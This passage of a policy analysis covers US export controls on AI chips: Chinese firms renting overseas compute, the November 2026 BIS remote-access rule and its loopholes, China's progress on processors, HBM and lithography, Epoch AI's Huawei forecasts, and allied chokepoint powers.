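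Tracking would help least with chips already sold. A software update might add location checks to many of them, but the owner would have to install it, and the owner of a smuggled chip has no reason to. The March 2026 version of the Chip Security Act applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it might never cover a chip that stays with its current owner.

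## Renting chips in other countries

A chip in Malaysia can pass every location check while a company in Beijing uses it. The company sends its training program and data over the internet, runs the program on the Malaysian chips and downloads the finished model, so no hardware crosses a border after the chips first arrive.

Until November 2026 companies generally assumed that this was legal. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned companies did not expressly address arrangements in which, for example, a Malaysian company bought chips and rented them to a Chinese one.

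A provider can cut off a remote customer in minutes, while a smuggled chip keeps working for years. Regulators can therefore use rental controls to take computing power away from a company that already has it, which they can't do with controls on factories.

### How Johor filled with data centers

Johor benefited when neighboring Singapore, which was short of power, stopped approving new data centers from 2019 to 2022, and Singapore has approved few since. Malaysia offered tax breaks, faster permits and industrial electricity at half Singapore's price or less, ServerNews reports. By November 2026 Malaysia had 117 data centers, and the industry accounted for 35.2% of the investment the country had approved that year, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

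Much of the demand came from China. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, moved some training of their latest language models to leased data centers in Southeast Asia, according to Financial Times reporting in Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*. The shift began after the US restricted the H20 in April 2025. DeepSeek kept its training in China because it had bought enough Nvidia chips before the bans.

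Several companies usually stand between the chipmaker and the Chinese user. The investment bank Natixis estimates that only 16% of Southeast Asia's data centers are self-built, compared with 48% in the United States (*US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*, The Business Times, 2026). In the rest, one company owns the building and others install servers there. ServerNews describes one chain in which Aivres, a US-registered company with close ties to the Chinese server maker Inspur, helps buy Nvidia servers for an operator called Aolani, which rents their computing power to ByteDance.

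ByteDance and Alibaba also tried to own the chips. ChinaTalk reports that they applied for licenses to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but that BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Those chips would provide about as much computing power as all Chinese companies together are thought to rent abroad.

### How much Chinese companies rent

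Data centers rarely name their customers, and Chinese companies disclose very little about what they rent. The published estimates are therefore rough.

| Estimate | Rented computing power (H100e) | Share of China's total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | about 1 million | over a third |
| *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, May 2026 | 670,000 to 9 million | not given |
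| IFP, for 2026 | 1 million | 22% to 24% |
| IFP, forecast for the end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 31% to 32% |
| ChinaTalk, late November 2026 | about 1.2 million | about a fifth |

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a wide range because its upper end includes possible Chinese use of cloud capacity that American labs aren't known to rent. According to the post, 670,000 is more likely if press reports of leases are accurate. IFP's figures come from several news reports, which differ slightly. ServerNews gives the amounts, while iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) gives shares of 24% and 31%.

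ChinaTalk has also published a much higher share, saying on November 17, 2026 that rented chips supplied two-fifths of China's AI computing power. This may be its April estimate rounded up, since 1 million out of its April total of 2.8 million is 36%. A week later it published a new model that put the share at about a fifth. The amount of rented computing power had not fallen, but if 1.2 million H100e is a fifth of China's total, that total is about 6 million, more than twice the April estimate.

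A total of 6 million H100e, including rented chips, would give China about 13% of the 45 million that should exist worldwide by the end of 2026. That is just under the 14% maximum that allows a five-to-one American lead. Without the rented chips, China's share would be about 11%.

Rented chips matter more for training than these shares suggest, because they tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk estimates that they provide a third of the computing power China can use to train its most advanced models, though it calls its numbers illustrative. In a single contract, Tencent had reportedly arranged to lease 100,000 chips from Oracle for five years, enough to build the whole cluster that the training limit in the earlier example was meant to prevent. Oracle canceled the lease in early November 2026 after US officials expressed concern.

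Natixis estimates that 32% of working data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese links, or 63% if every unidentified tenant is Chinese. These estimates cover all kinds of data centers, so they can't be converted directly into figures for AI chips.

### What section 744.24 requires

The November 2026 rule added section 744.24 to the export regulations. It requires a license to export, re-export or transfer AI chips to a foreign data center if the supplier knows the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

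The National Law Review (2026) uses a TPP of 15,832 for the H100, which gives:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data center can thus rent 757 H100s, or 222 of Nvidia's newer B300s, to Chinese companies without a license. If the H100s ran at 30% of their rated speed, they would take about 14 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. They could still serve a finished model to many users.

The limit applies to the combined computing power of "linked data centers," sites that share resources and workloads over a network as if they were one. An operator therefore can't avoid it by putting 700 H100s in each of five connected buildings.

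A change of use counts as an in-country transfer, so an operator can also need a license long after the chips are delivered. If a Japanese customer gives up 2,000 H100s in a Malaysian data center and a Chinese company takes them over, the operator needs a license even if someone else imported the chips. WilmerHale notes that American companies' data centers abroad get no exemption.

BIS now expects a server maker to obtain, and be able to produce, the data center's records of checks on its own customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls each one. If the data center can't or won't supply this information, BIS presumes that the server maker knows of a prohibited use unless the server maker resolves the doubt before shipping. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule can also apply when a customer outside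 the restricted countries trains models for a Chinese company.

Data centers that were already renting more than the limit to such companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to obtain a license. If they continue without one, they face "future export restrictions." The timetable is tight because BIS's review of an application can take 90 days. BIS will decide case by case and has not said what factors it will consider.

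### The exemption for recommender systems

A data center needs no license for computing power that it provides only for a "commercial recommender system," such as the software that chooses the next video on TikTok or suggests products in an online store. The system may only rank, filter or suggest things, and software that generates text, images or other new content doesn't qualify. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS.

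This exemption could be very large. Chris McGuire warned that a broad reading would create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through." DayOne, which runs the two biggest Johor sites linked to Chinese tenants, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance. ByteDance needs computing power for recommendations, but it also develops language models, and the same Nvidia chips work for both. To enforce the exemption, BIS would need to know what the chips are used for as well as who rents them.

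The exemption's legal status is also uncertain. Katten points out that the rule's introduction gives data centers serving recommender systems only 90 days before they need a license, which seems to contradict the exemption.

### Three ways to rent 5,000 H100s

Suppose a Chinese lab wants to rent 5,000 H100s from a single operator in Malaysia. That comes to about 79 million TPP, more than six times the limit. The operator needs a license before starting the service, or by February 17 if it was already providing it. Anyone who knows about the arrangement also needs a license to send more AI chips to that data center. If BIS denies the operator's license, the operator would have to limit the lab to 757 H100s.

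The rule easily covers this lab on paper, but enforcing it depends largely on whether the operator wants more American chips. An operator that is still growing would lose its supply if BIS put it on the Entity List, but one that already has all the chips it needs and no business in the United States could ignore BIS for several years.

If the lab instead rents 500 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers, each contract is for about 7.9 million TPP, and no provider needs a license because of the lab alone. But the limit seems to apply to all of a provider's Chinese customers together. A provider that already rented 300 H100s to another Chinese company would exceed the limit by adding 500. So the lab would have to find ten providers with little other Chinese business.

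The lab could try to connect the ten sites and train one model across them. The sites might then count as linked data centers, since the definition includes digital links. But the license requirement depends on what a company knows, and each provider would see only its own 500 chips. Nobody has a duty to add up the ten contracts. BIS could do so if every provider reported its Chinese customers, but the rule doesn't require providers below the limit to report them.

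Splitting an order is a much smaller problem for running models than for training them. The lab can put a copy of its model at each site and send each user's question to whichever site is free. Training across ten sites is harder because the chips have to constantly exchange results.

The lab can rent all 5,000 H100s from one provider in Virginia without a license, and it could rent 50,000 on the same terms. Chips installed in an American data center have not been exported, and a change of user inside the United States isn't an in-country transfer. According to TweakTown's *Loophole*, The Information reported that the Chinese company ByteDance was renting Nvidia chips from Oracle inside the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks Chinese companies probably still rent chips this way, but it found much less evidence of this than of rentals in Southeast Asia.

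McGuire expects Chinese companies to move their rented computing from Johor to Northern Virginia until Commerce closes this gap. That would at least put the chips where American officials can inspect them and courts can order a provider to stop. But no one has to tell the government about the rental, so officials might not know where to look.

None of these controls would stop a company whose home country isn't under an arms embargo. A British or Indian lab working for itself could rent 100,000 H100s in Malaysia without triggering section 744.24. That makes sense for a rule meant to keep China behind, but a government trying to prevent all large unlicensed training runs would have to apply the checks to every customer.

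In ChinaTalk's model, for every additional 10% of China's rented computing power that the rule actually stops, China's computing power for advanced training would be delayed by a little over a month as of the end of 2028. ChinaTalk's headline estimate of a six-month delay therefore corresponds to stopping somewhat more than half of the rentals. The model measures only computing power, and Chinese labs may be less far behind in model quality.

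### Whether BIS can regulate a service

BIS can license exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. Renting out a chip's computing power involves none of these in the ordinary sense, and BIS took the same view in 2009 and 2014.

The rule's legal basis is probably stronger for some provisions than for others. It looks strongest where a supplier ships new chips, because BIS has long required licenses for goods based on what the buyer will do with them. It is less certain where an operator rents out chips it already has, although BIS can point to its definition of a transfer, which includes a change of use. The legal basis for the 90-day deadline seems weakest. A data center that continues an existing service has neither shipped chips nor changed how they are used, and WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition a license would lift.

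BIS also says that some rentals were already illegal under the 2023 rule, which required a license for chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. According to the new rule's introduction, that phrase always covered data centers where such a company was the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning it used more than half of the computing power. According to Holland & Knight, BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

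This reading is possible, since a data center built entirely for ByteDance is in some sense "for" ByteDance. But BIS acted for years as if it didn't hold that view. In May 2025 it said that supplying chips to a cloud provider that would train models for Chinese companies was a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS would hardly have needed a warning sign if the rental itself was already a violation. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable," and a company that BIS tried to punish for such an arrangement would have a good argument that it lacked fair notice.

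BIS had also supported a bill to give it more authority, which suggests it doubted that it had enough. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access in addition to exports, re-exports and transfers, and penalize violations. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Senators from both parties sponsored a Senate version, but the bill has not become law. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

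The act could also close the Virginia gap. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes the act as covering foreign persons' remote access to items subject to US export regulations, and chips inside the United States are subject to those regulations. BIS would still have to write a rule to use this power.

Congress may legislate first. Eastland reports that the remote access limits in the AI OVERWATCH Act, now part of the defense bill, cover overseas data centers. Such a law would make the November rule much harder to challenge in court, at least for future rentals.

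### A few large clouds or many small ones

Large cloud companies are easier to police. They have American business to lose, staff who can investigate a customer's owners, and other customers for any chips that a Chinese company gives up. Oracle dropped its Tencent lease before any rule required it to. But with many thousands of customers, these companies can still easily overlook a front company that rents 800 chips.

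Small providers often depend on Chinese customers. One Singapore-based group said it was "difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the US," according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Natixis cites a model in which a B200 cluster bought mostly with debt must be rented out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs. An operator with such a cluster could lose money by checking who ultimately owns its biggest customer.

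Nvidia can put pressure on small providers that BIS would struggle to supervise. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that Nvidia has told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese companies. Nvidia gave the instruction verbally, has not confirmed it, and applies it only to new contracts. A provider with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies under Nvidia's quota, but only 757 under section 744.24 without a license from BIS.

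The rule may push Chinese customers toward small providers. A large cloud company that links its foreign data centers appears to get a single allowance of 757 H100s for all its Chinese customers, while ten independent providers each get their own allowance of that size. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

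For now, the trade is concentrated enough that a small number of inspectors could cover it. By ChinaTalk's count, three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Chinese companies would need nearly 1,600 unconnected data centers to keep renting 1.2 million H100e without exceeding the limit at any of them. A lab that wanted 100,000 H100s would need 133 data centers and would have to train its model across all of them.

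## Whether China can replace the controlled supplies

Smuggled and rented Nvidia chips still come from TSMC, so a government with power over TSMC can limit them at the source. It has no such power over chips that China makes with its own machines and memory, so a chokepoint works only until the barred buyer has a substitute.

China would also have to make enough of the substitute. If Huawei designed a chip as fast as Nvidia's best but could make only 10,000 a year, China would still be far behind. A country's output of computing power is the number of chips it makes multiplied by the power of each, and China trails on both. Packaging is one of China's strengths, so the main obstacles are processors, memory and lithography machines.

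### Processors without EUV

SMIC prints its most advanced processors with ASML's immersion DUV machines. In these machines, a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer focuses the light more sharply, as Kwang and Lee explain in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* The finest patterns still need several exposures, which have to line up almost perfectly.

SMIC's densest process, N+3, is good enough for phone chips. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) describes a teardown of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor made on N+3. TechInsights concluded that the process would not be viable for data center chips because their dies are much larger.

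Size matters because a single defect can ruin a die, and a large die is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random across the wafer:

share of working dies = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone processor, assuming that 70% of the dies work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. The same calculation gives 18% for the 665 mm² dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C and 35% for the roughly 400 mm² dies in the newer Ascend 950. Huawei probably chose smaller dies for this reason, since at these rates SMIC needs half as much wafer area to produce the same area of working processor.

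SMIC's real yields are uncertain. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports of yields below 50% for SMIC's 7-nanometer process, compared with 90% at TSMC.

TechInsights' conclusion looks too strong if it means that China can't make these chips at all. Since early 2026, Huawei has been mass-producing one version of the Ascend 950, which uses dies made on N+3. Low yields might ruin a foundry that had to make a profit, but the Chinese government can cover the losses. Money helps less with capacity, because every ruined die uses up time on machines that SMIC can't easily replace.

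### Memory

China's largest memory maker, CXMT, began in 2016 with money from the city of Hefei and later licensed patents that had belonged to Qimonda, a bankrupt German company. It is now the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary memory, according to *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026).

CXMT is much weaker in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Wang and colleagues estimate that about 35% of its HBM dies work and that 70% of those survive stacking, so about 25% of all dies end up usable. In June 2026 CXMT was still struggling to supply stacks of eight dies reliably. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM without saying who made it.

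CXMT also has a financial reason to make ordinary memory instead of HBM. Ordinary memory is scarce and very profitable, and a wafer yields more than three times as many bits of it as of HBM. CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about seven times that of a year earlier, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The prospectus for CXMT's stock market listing doesn't mention HBM.

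At the end of 2025, CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM. Wang and colleagues expect 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028, partly because they assume that the government will push for it. That assumption seems reasonable because state funds own more than 30% of the company.

Foreign HBM also still reaches China. Industry sources told Wang and colleagues that some companies ship it inside partly assembled systems, which the export rules don't treat as finished AI chips. Someone in China can then remove the memory and package it with a Chinese processor.

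### Chinese DUV machines

China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. SMIC can keep producing with the ones it has. If imports stopped, it would need Chinese machines to expand production. It would also need them to replace its ASML machines if ASML had to stop servicing those, as the proposed MATCH Act would require.

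A state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, has started making immersion DUV machines. It plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML delivers roughly 130 in a typical year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. SMIC, CXMT and another foundry will use the first ones for testing. Many components still come from Japan, and late deliveries have held back production, so new export controls could hold it back further.

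Forecasts for China's DUV lithography machines differ by several years. The bank UBS expects China to produce them in high volume within two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects large-scale commercial use at 7 nanometers only in the mid-2030s. Both could be right, because a company can build many machines before chipmakers trust them with the most demanding layers. Chinese chipmakers have avoided domestic lithography machines whenever they could get ASML's. They now have less choice, because at least 50% of the equipment for new factory capacity has had to be Chinese since the end of 2025.

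### The EUV prototype

Chinese researchers completed a prototype EUV machine in a secret Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, helped build it with parts from old ASML machines. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip by December 2025. The team had particular trouble getting optics like those Zeiss makes for ASML.

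Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), a Russian-language news report.

Chinese EUV light sources are also too weak. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, while ASML's production machines have about 600. Each exposure needs a certain amount of light, so a machine with a weaker source processes fewer wafers per hour. A startup called Langdao Silex claims 15 watts, and The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* cites an estimate that the company needs another three to five years to turn its source into a product. Even then, the company would have only one part of a lithography machine.

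| Who | Event | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese government target, via Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project, via Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, via AI Futures Project | Machines not yet ready for commercial production | by 2030 |
| UBS, via TrendForce | EUV machines | unlikely before about 2036 |
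| AI Futures Project | Large-scale commercial production at 5 nanometers | 2037–2044 |

These dates conflict less than they seem to, because a first working chip can come years before commercial production. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but its customers didn't sell chips made with EUV until 2019. In The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026), the materials scientist Ahn Jin-ho says China could demonstrate a single machine but is unlikely to have one suited to high-volume manufacturing within a decade.

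The AI Futures Project based its forecast on ASML's history. It judged the Shenzhen prototype similar to machines that ASML had between 2006 and 2008. TSMC began commercial 5-nanometer production with EUV in 2020, 12 to 14 years later. Adding that to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039. The Western development program began in 1997, 23 years before TSMC's production, and the later dates come from adding 23 years to possible starting dates for China's program.

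China could be faster than ASML because it knows which approach worked, can hire people who have done it and doesn't need a quick profit. It could also be slower, because ASML could rely on suppliers like Zeiss that were already the best in the world. AI is probably the biggest uncertainty. ASML did most of its work without capable AI systems. A Chinese team could now use them to write control software and run simulations, but it would still need to do some physical testing.

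### Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei

Huawei's output shows the combined effect of these problems. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Huawei compares much worse with Nvidia in computing power than in number of chips.

| 2026 estimate | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
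| H100e per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 times |
| Total H100e | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 times |

Even at the favorable end of Epoch AI's range, Huawei would make only 6% as much computing power as Nvidia.

HBM limits Huawei's production. Epoch AI based its estimate on the memory Huawei could get. Of the roughly 1.5 million chips in the estimate, about 750,000 are Ascend 950PRs, which use slower memory that CXMT could supply. Another 430,000 are 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM. The remaining 320,000 are Ascend 950DTs, 240,000 with Chinese HBM and 80,000 with smuggled HBM.

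If Huawei used only Chinese HBM once the stockpile was gone, it would make just under 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Epoch AI also estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supplied to it, its 2028 output would rise to about 11 million H100e, still only 11% of Nvidia's. That much memory would cost over $40 billion, and Epoch AI calls the scenario implausible.

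China's memory production grows quickly in this forecast, but Nvidia's chips also improve. The next table compares Nvidia with Huawei, assuming Huawei has only Chinese HBM.

| Nvidia's lead | 2026 | 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |

Huawei hopes to improve its chips by stacking two layers of processor, a method it calls LogicFolding and already uses in a phone processor. Stacking worsens the yield problem because both layers have to work. With the yields in Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer phone processors would work, but only about 1% of two-layer chips made from 800 mm² dies. Huawei doesn't plan to use the method in an AI chip until 2030, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have a stacked chip in 2028.

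### Where the forecast could be wrong

Huawei would need a strong second half to reach the 2026 figure of 1.5 million AI chips. It shipped 572,000 in China from January to June, according to IDC data in Baptista and Pan's *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, so it would have to ship about 930,000 more by December. Some of those would use Chinese HBM, which may not yet exist in large quantities.

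For later years, the assumption most likely to fail is probably that all Huawei's chips will use HBM. The 1% forecast leaves out chips like the 950PR, which uses slower memory. At about half an H100e each, the 750,000 950PRs expected in 2026 have roughly three times the computing power of the 950DTs with Chinese HBM. NDTV Profit's *Huawei Steps Up AI Chip Race With 11 New Chips* (2026) reports that Huawei plans a PR version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, for the third quarter of 2027. If that also uses slower memory, Huawei's output could be well over 1% of Nvidia's without any foreign HBM, though the chips would be less useful for writing long answers.

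The Chinese government could also make CXMT devote 40% of its wafers to HBM in 2028, instead of the 20% that Wang and colleagues expect. Huawei's output from Chinese HBM might then double, but it would still be only about 2% of Nvidia's, and SMIC might not be able to make enough processors to go with the memory.

Huawei has brought its next training chip, the 960DT, forward by three quarters to the first quarter of 2027. But as long as memory is the limit, a better chip raises total computing output only if it does more computing with each gigabyte of memory.

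The comparison also depends on how much HBM Nvidia puts in each chip. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's main chip in 2028, the Rubin Ultra, will have 256 gigabytes, but reports range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. At a terabyte per chip, Nvidia could make only about a quarter as many chips from the same supply, and Huawei's share would rise to around 4%.

Other Chinese companies also design AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's domestically produced AI computing power, so all Chinese designers together might make 1.1 million H100e in 2026, or 5% of Nvidia's output. Even several of these changes together would not bring China close to Nvidia by 2028.

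### Whether controls speed up substitution

Castro (2026) argues in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that US controls helped convince China's companies and government that they could no longer depend on American technology. Chinese customers then gave Huawei the demand it needed to improve.

China has moved a long way in the direction Castro describes. Its government has put more than $200 billion into the chip industry, according to NPR's *In the shadow of U.S. export controls* (2025). Chip factories in China bought 35% of their equipment from Chinese suppliers in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. TrendForce reports that the memory maker YMTC, which got half its equipment from American suppliers before the US restricted it in 2022, is now moving toward factories with mostly Chinese tools.

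Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says in AP's *Nvidia’s AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) that the company had about 95% of China's AI chip market before the controls. IDC puts its share at 34% in the first half of 2026. Analysts had predicted a larger fall. The research firm Bernstein expected Nvidia to have 8% for the whole year, and TrendForce expected all foreign suppliers together to have about 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

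Market share is weak evidence of progress because it also rises when competitors can't sell. IDC's figures imply that Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips to China than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped at most 270,000 more. Other Chinese companies made up the rest. Many of the missing Nvidia chips were probably H20s. An Ascend 950 has more than three times the H20's total processing performance, so replacing H20s is much easier than replacing Nvidia's best chips.

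China was also seeking self-sufficiency long before 2022. It founded SMEE, a maker of lithography machines, in 2002 as part of a state program, and its 2015 industrial plan made EUV lithography a goal. It set up its main national chip fund in 2014. The fund's three rounds raised roughly €18 billion, €26 billion and €44 billion, based on figures in MERICS's *Semiconductors*. The second round was about 45% larger than the first, and the third, in 2024, was about 73% larger than the second. This is consistent with some acceleration after 2022, but three rounds are too few to establish a trend. The second round also came after the US restricted Huawei in 2019, so it may already have been a response to controls.

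People working on the EUV project told Reuters that export restrictions had slowed China's progress for years. They have more direct knowledge than most people in this debate.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating all controls alike. Export controls on AI chips give Huawei customers, while controls on lithography machines and HBM make it harder for Huawei to serve them. AP reports that Chinese demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, so extra customers can't raise Huawei's output much right now, although they can justify investing in more factories. The US could try to discourage substitution by selling chips while still restricting machines, but that might not work, because Beijing now requires companies to get approval even for Nvidia chips that the US allows.

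Whether the controls reduce China's total computing power depends on how much it would have had without them, including imports. It seems fairly clear that they do in the short term. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies applied to send China about 2.5 million more chips than the Commerce Department approved, and those chips would have provided at least 2.5 million H100e. Even if Huawei would have produced none of its 880,000 H100e in 2026 without the controls, China would have had more computing power with the imports. Some companies may have applied for more chips than they needed, and Beijing might have blocked some purchases, but the gap is large.

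The long-term effect is much harder to judge. A researcher could compare Chinese suppliers of restricted tools with Chinese suppliers of similar unrestricted tools, before and after 2022. If controls speed up substitution, the suppliers of restricted tools should have gained faster. There is a hint of this in the machines that bond stacked dies, which China can mostly still import. China's share of sales at the Dutch supplier Besi rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter, so Chinese companies were still buying foreign tools when they could. But the Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced its own bonding machine in March 2026, even without an import ban.

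### When a small share is enough

Huawei's low output does much more to keep China behind the United States than to stop it from training a powerful model. Even some Chinese commentators expect the controls to keep having an effect. Xiang Ligang, a telecom analyst, said in Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* that American models could stay ahead "for quite some time", citing the cost of large training clusters.

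But 880,000 H100e is almost nine times the size of the cluster used earlier as an example of what a licensing regime might forbid. Even if Huawei's chips were only half as efficient in practice as H100s, a cluster of 100,000 H100e would finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 11 weeks.

Huawei's Ascend chips are difficult to use together. DeepSeek tried to train a model on them with help from Huawei's engineers, but it couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's output is also spread among many customers. Blablová and Rahman still conclude that such problems make training a leading model in China more expensive but don't prevent it.

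The computing power needed to reach any fixed level of AI ability also falls over time, as James Sanders of CNAS points out in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*. If it fell by two-thirds each year, matching a 2026 model would take a ninth as much computing power by 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output from Chinese HBM to grow about eightfold over the same two years, from roughly 120,000 H100e to almost 1 million. Together, these changes would make Huawei's yearly output go about 70 times as far toward matching a 2026 model, though it would still be only 1% of Nvidia's.

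Epoch AI estimates that, in an optimistic scenario, Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in 2030. That is less than a fifth of the output Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028, but enough for at least 120 clusters of 100,000 H100e each. Only the Chinese government, not ASML or TSMC, could keep those chips from unlicensed users, by licensing what Chinese factories sell.

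## The governments that hold the chokepoints

The lithography machines, wafers and memory for AI chips come mainly from the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The United States can control these supplies only if those governments adopt similar rules or it can force their companies to obey American ones. After the United States introduced its October 2022 controls, a US official told Reuters that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us."

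### What allied governments can do

In early 2025, all four governments could require licenses for particular machines or chips, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*. But they mostly lacked the broader American tools, and none had a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. Their export laws grew out of international agreements on weapons, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. Adding an item to Wassenaar's control list requires the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take three years. The arrangement's founding document also rules out targeting any one country.

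| Government | Main chokepoint | Powers and recent policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines | Has required licenses for more types of chipmaking machine since September 2023, using an EU provision that lets members act alone for public security |
| Japan | Nikon's lithography machines and Tokyo Electron's other chipmaking tools | Has required licenses for 23 types of equipment since July 2023, without presuming denial |
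| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory (HBM) from SK Hynix and Samsung | Can block transfers of valuable industrial technology to China, even without a military link |
| Taiwan | TSMC's wafers and packaging | Restricts citizens and companies from helping China's chip industry; has required permits for exports to Huawei and SMIC since June 2025 |

If export controls don't cover foreign production, companies can avoid them by producing abroad. In 2019, during a dispute with South Korea, Japan began requiring individual licenses to export certain chipmaking chemicals there. Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which was legal.

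Slow coordination also gives China time to buy equipment before controls take effect. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their equipment controls in March 2023 but didn't enforce them until that summer or later. China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, and most came from those two countries.

CSIS concludes that missing legal powers can't fully explain the gap between American and allied controls, since the Netherlands and Japan acted under laws they already had. Political will also matters. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the Dutch government, under US pressure, stopped ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019. The Dutch government has been less willing to restrict older machines.

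The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, explained his government's position in written answers to parliament (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen*, 2026). He wrote that EU law treats all countries alike and requires officials to judge each application on its merits, and that an export control is not an export ban. Washington instead wants a rule for the whole of China under which officials normally refuse applications.

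The US has sometimes acted without an ally's agreement. In December 2024 it applied its memory controls to HBM made in South Korea, with a possible exemption if Seoul adopted equivalent rules. It also has influence over Samsung and SK Hynix because their factories in China need American equipment. The Congressional Research Service reports that BIS withdrew those factories' standing permission to receive that equipment, effective at the end of 2025.

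Chips pass through the ports and data centers of Malaysia and Singapore, though neither country makes any of the scarce components. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship advanced AI chips of American origin, which gives its own customs officers a law to enforce. Singapore relies more on fraud law. In February 2025 it charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about where the servers would go. Fraud law lets a country act against smugglers without adopting American export rules, but prosecutors have to prove that someone lied.

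### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the MATCH Act, short for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware. It would press allies to match US controls on chipmaking equipment.

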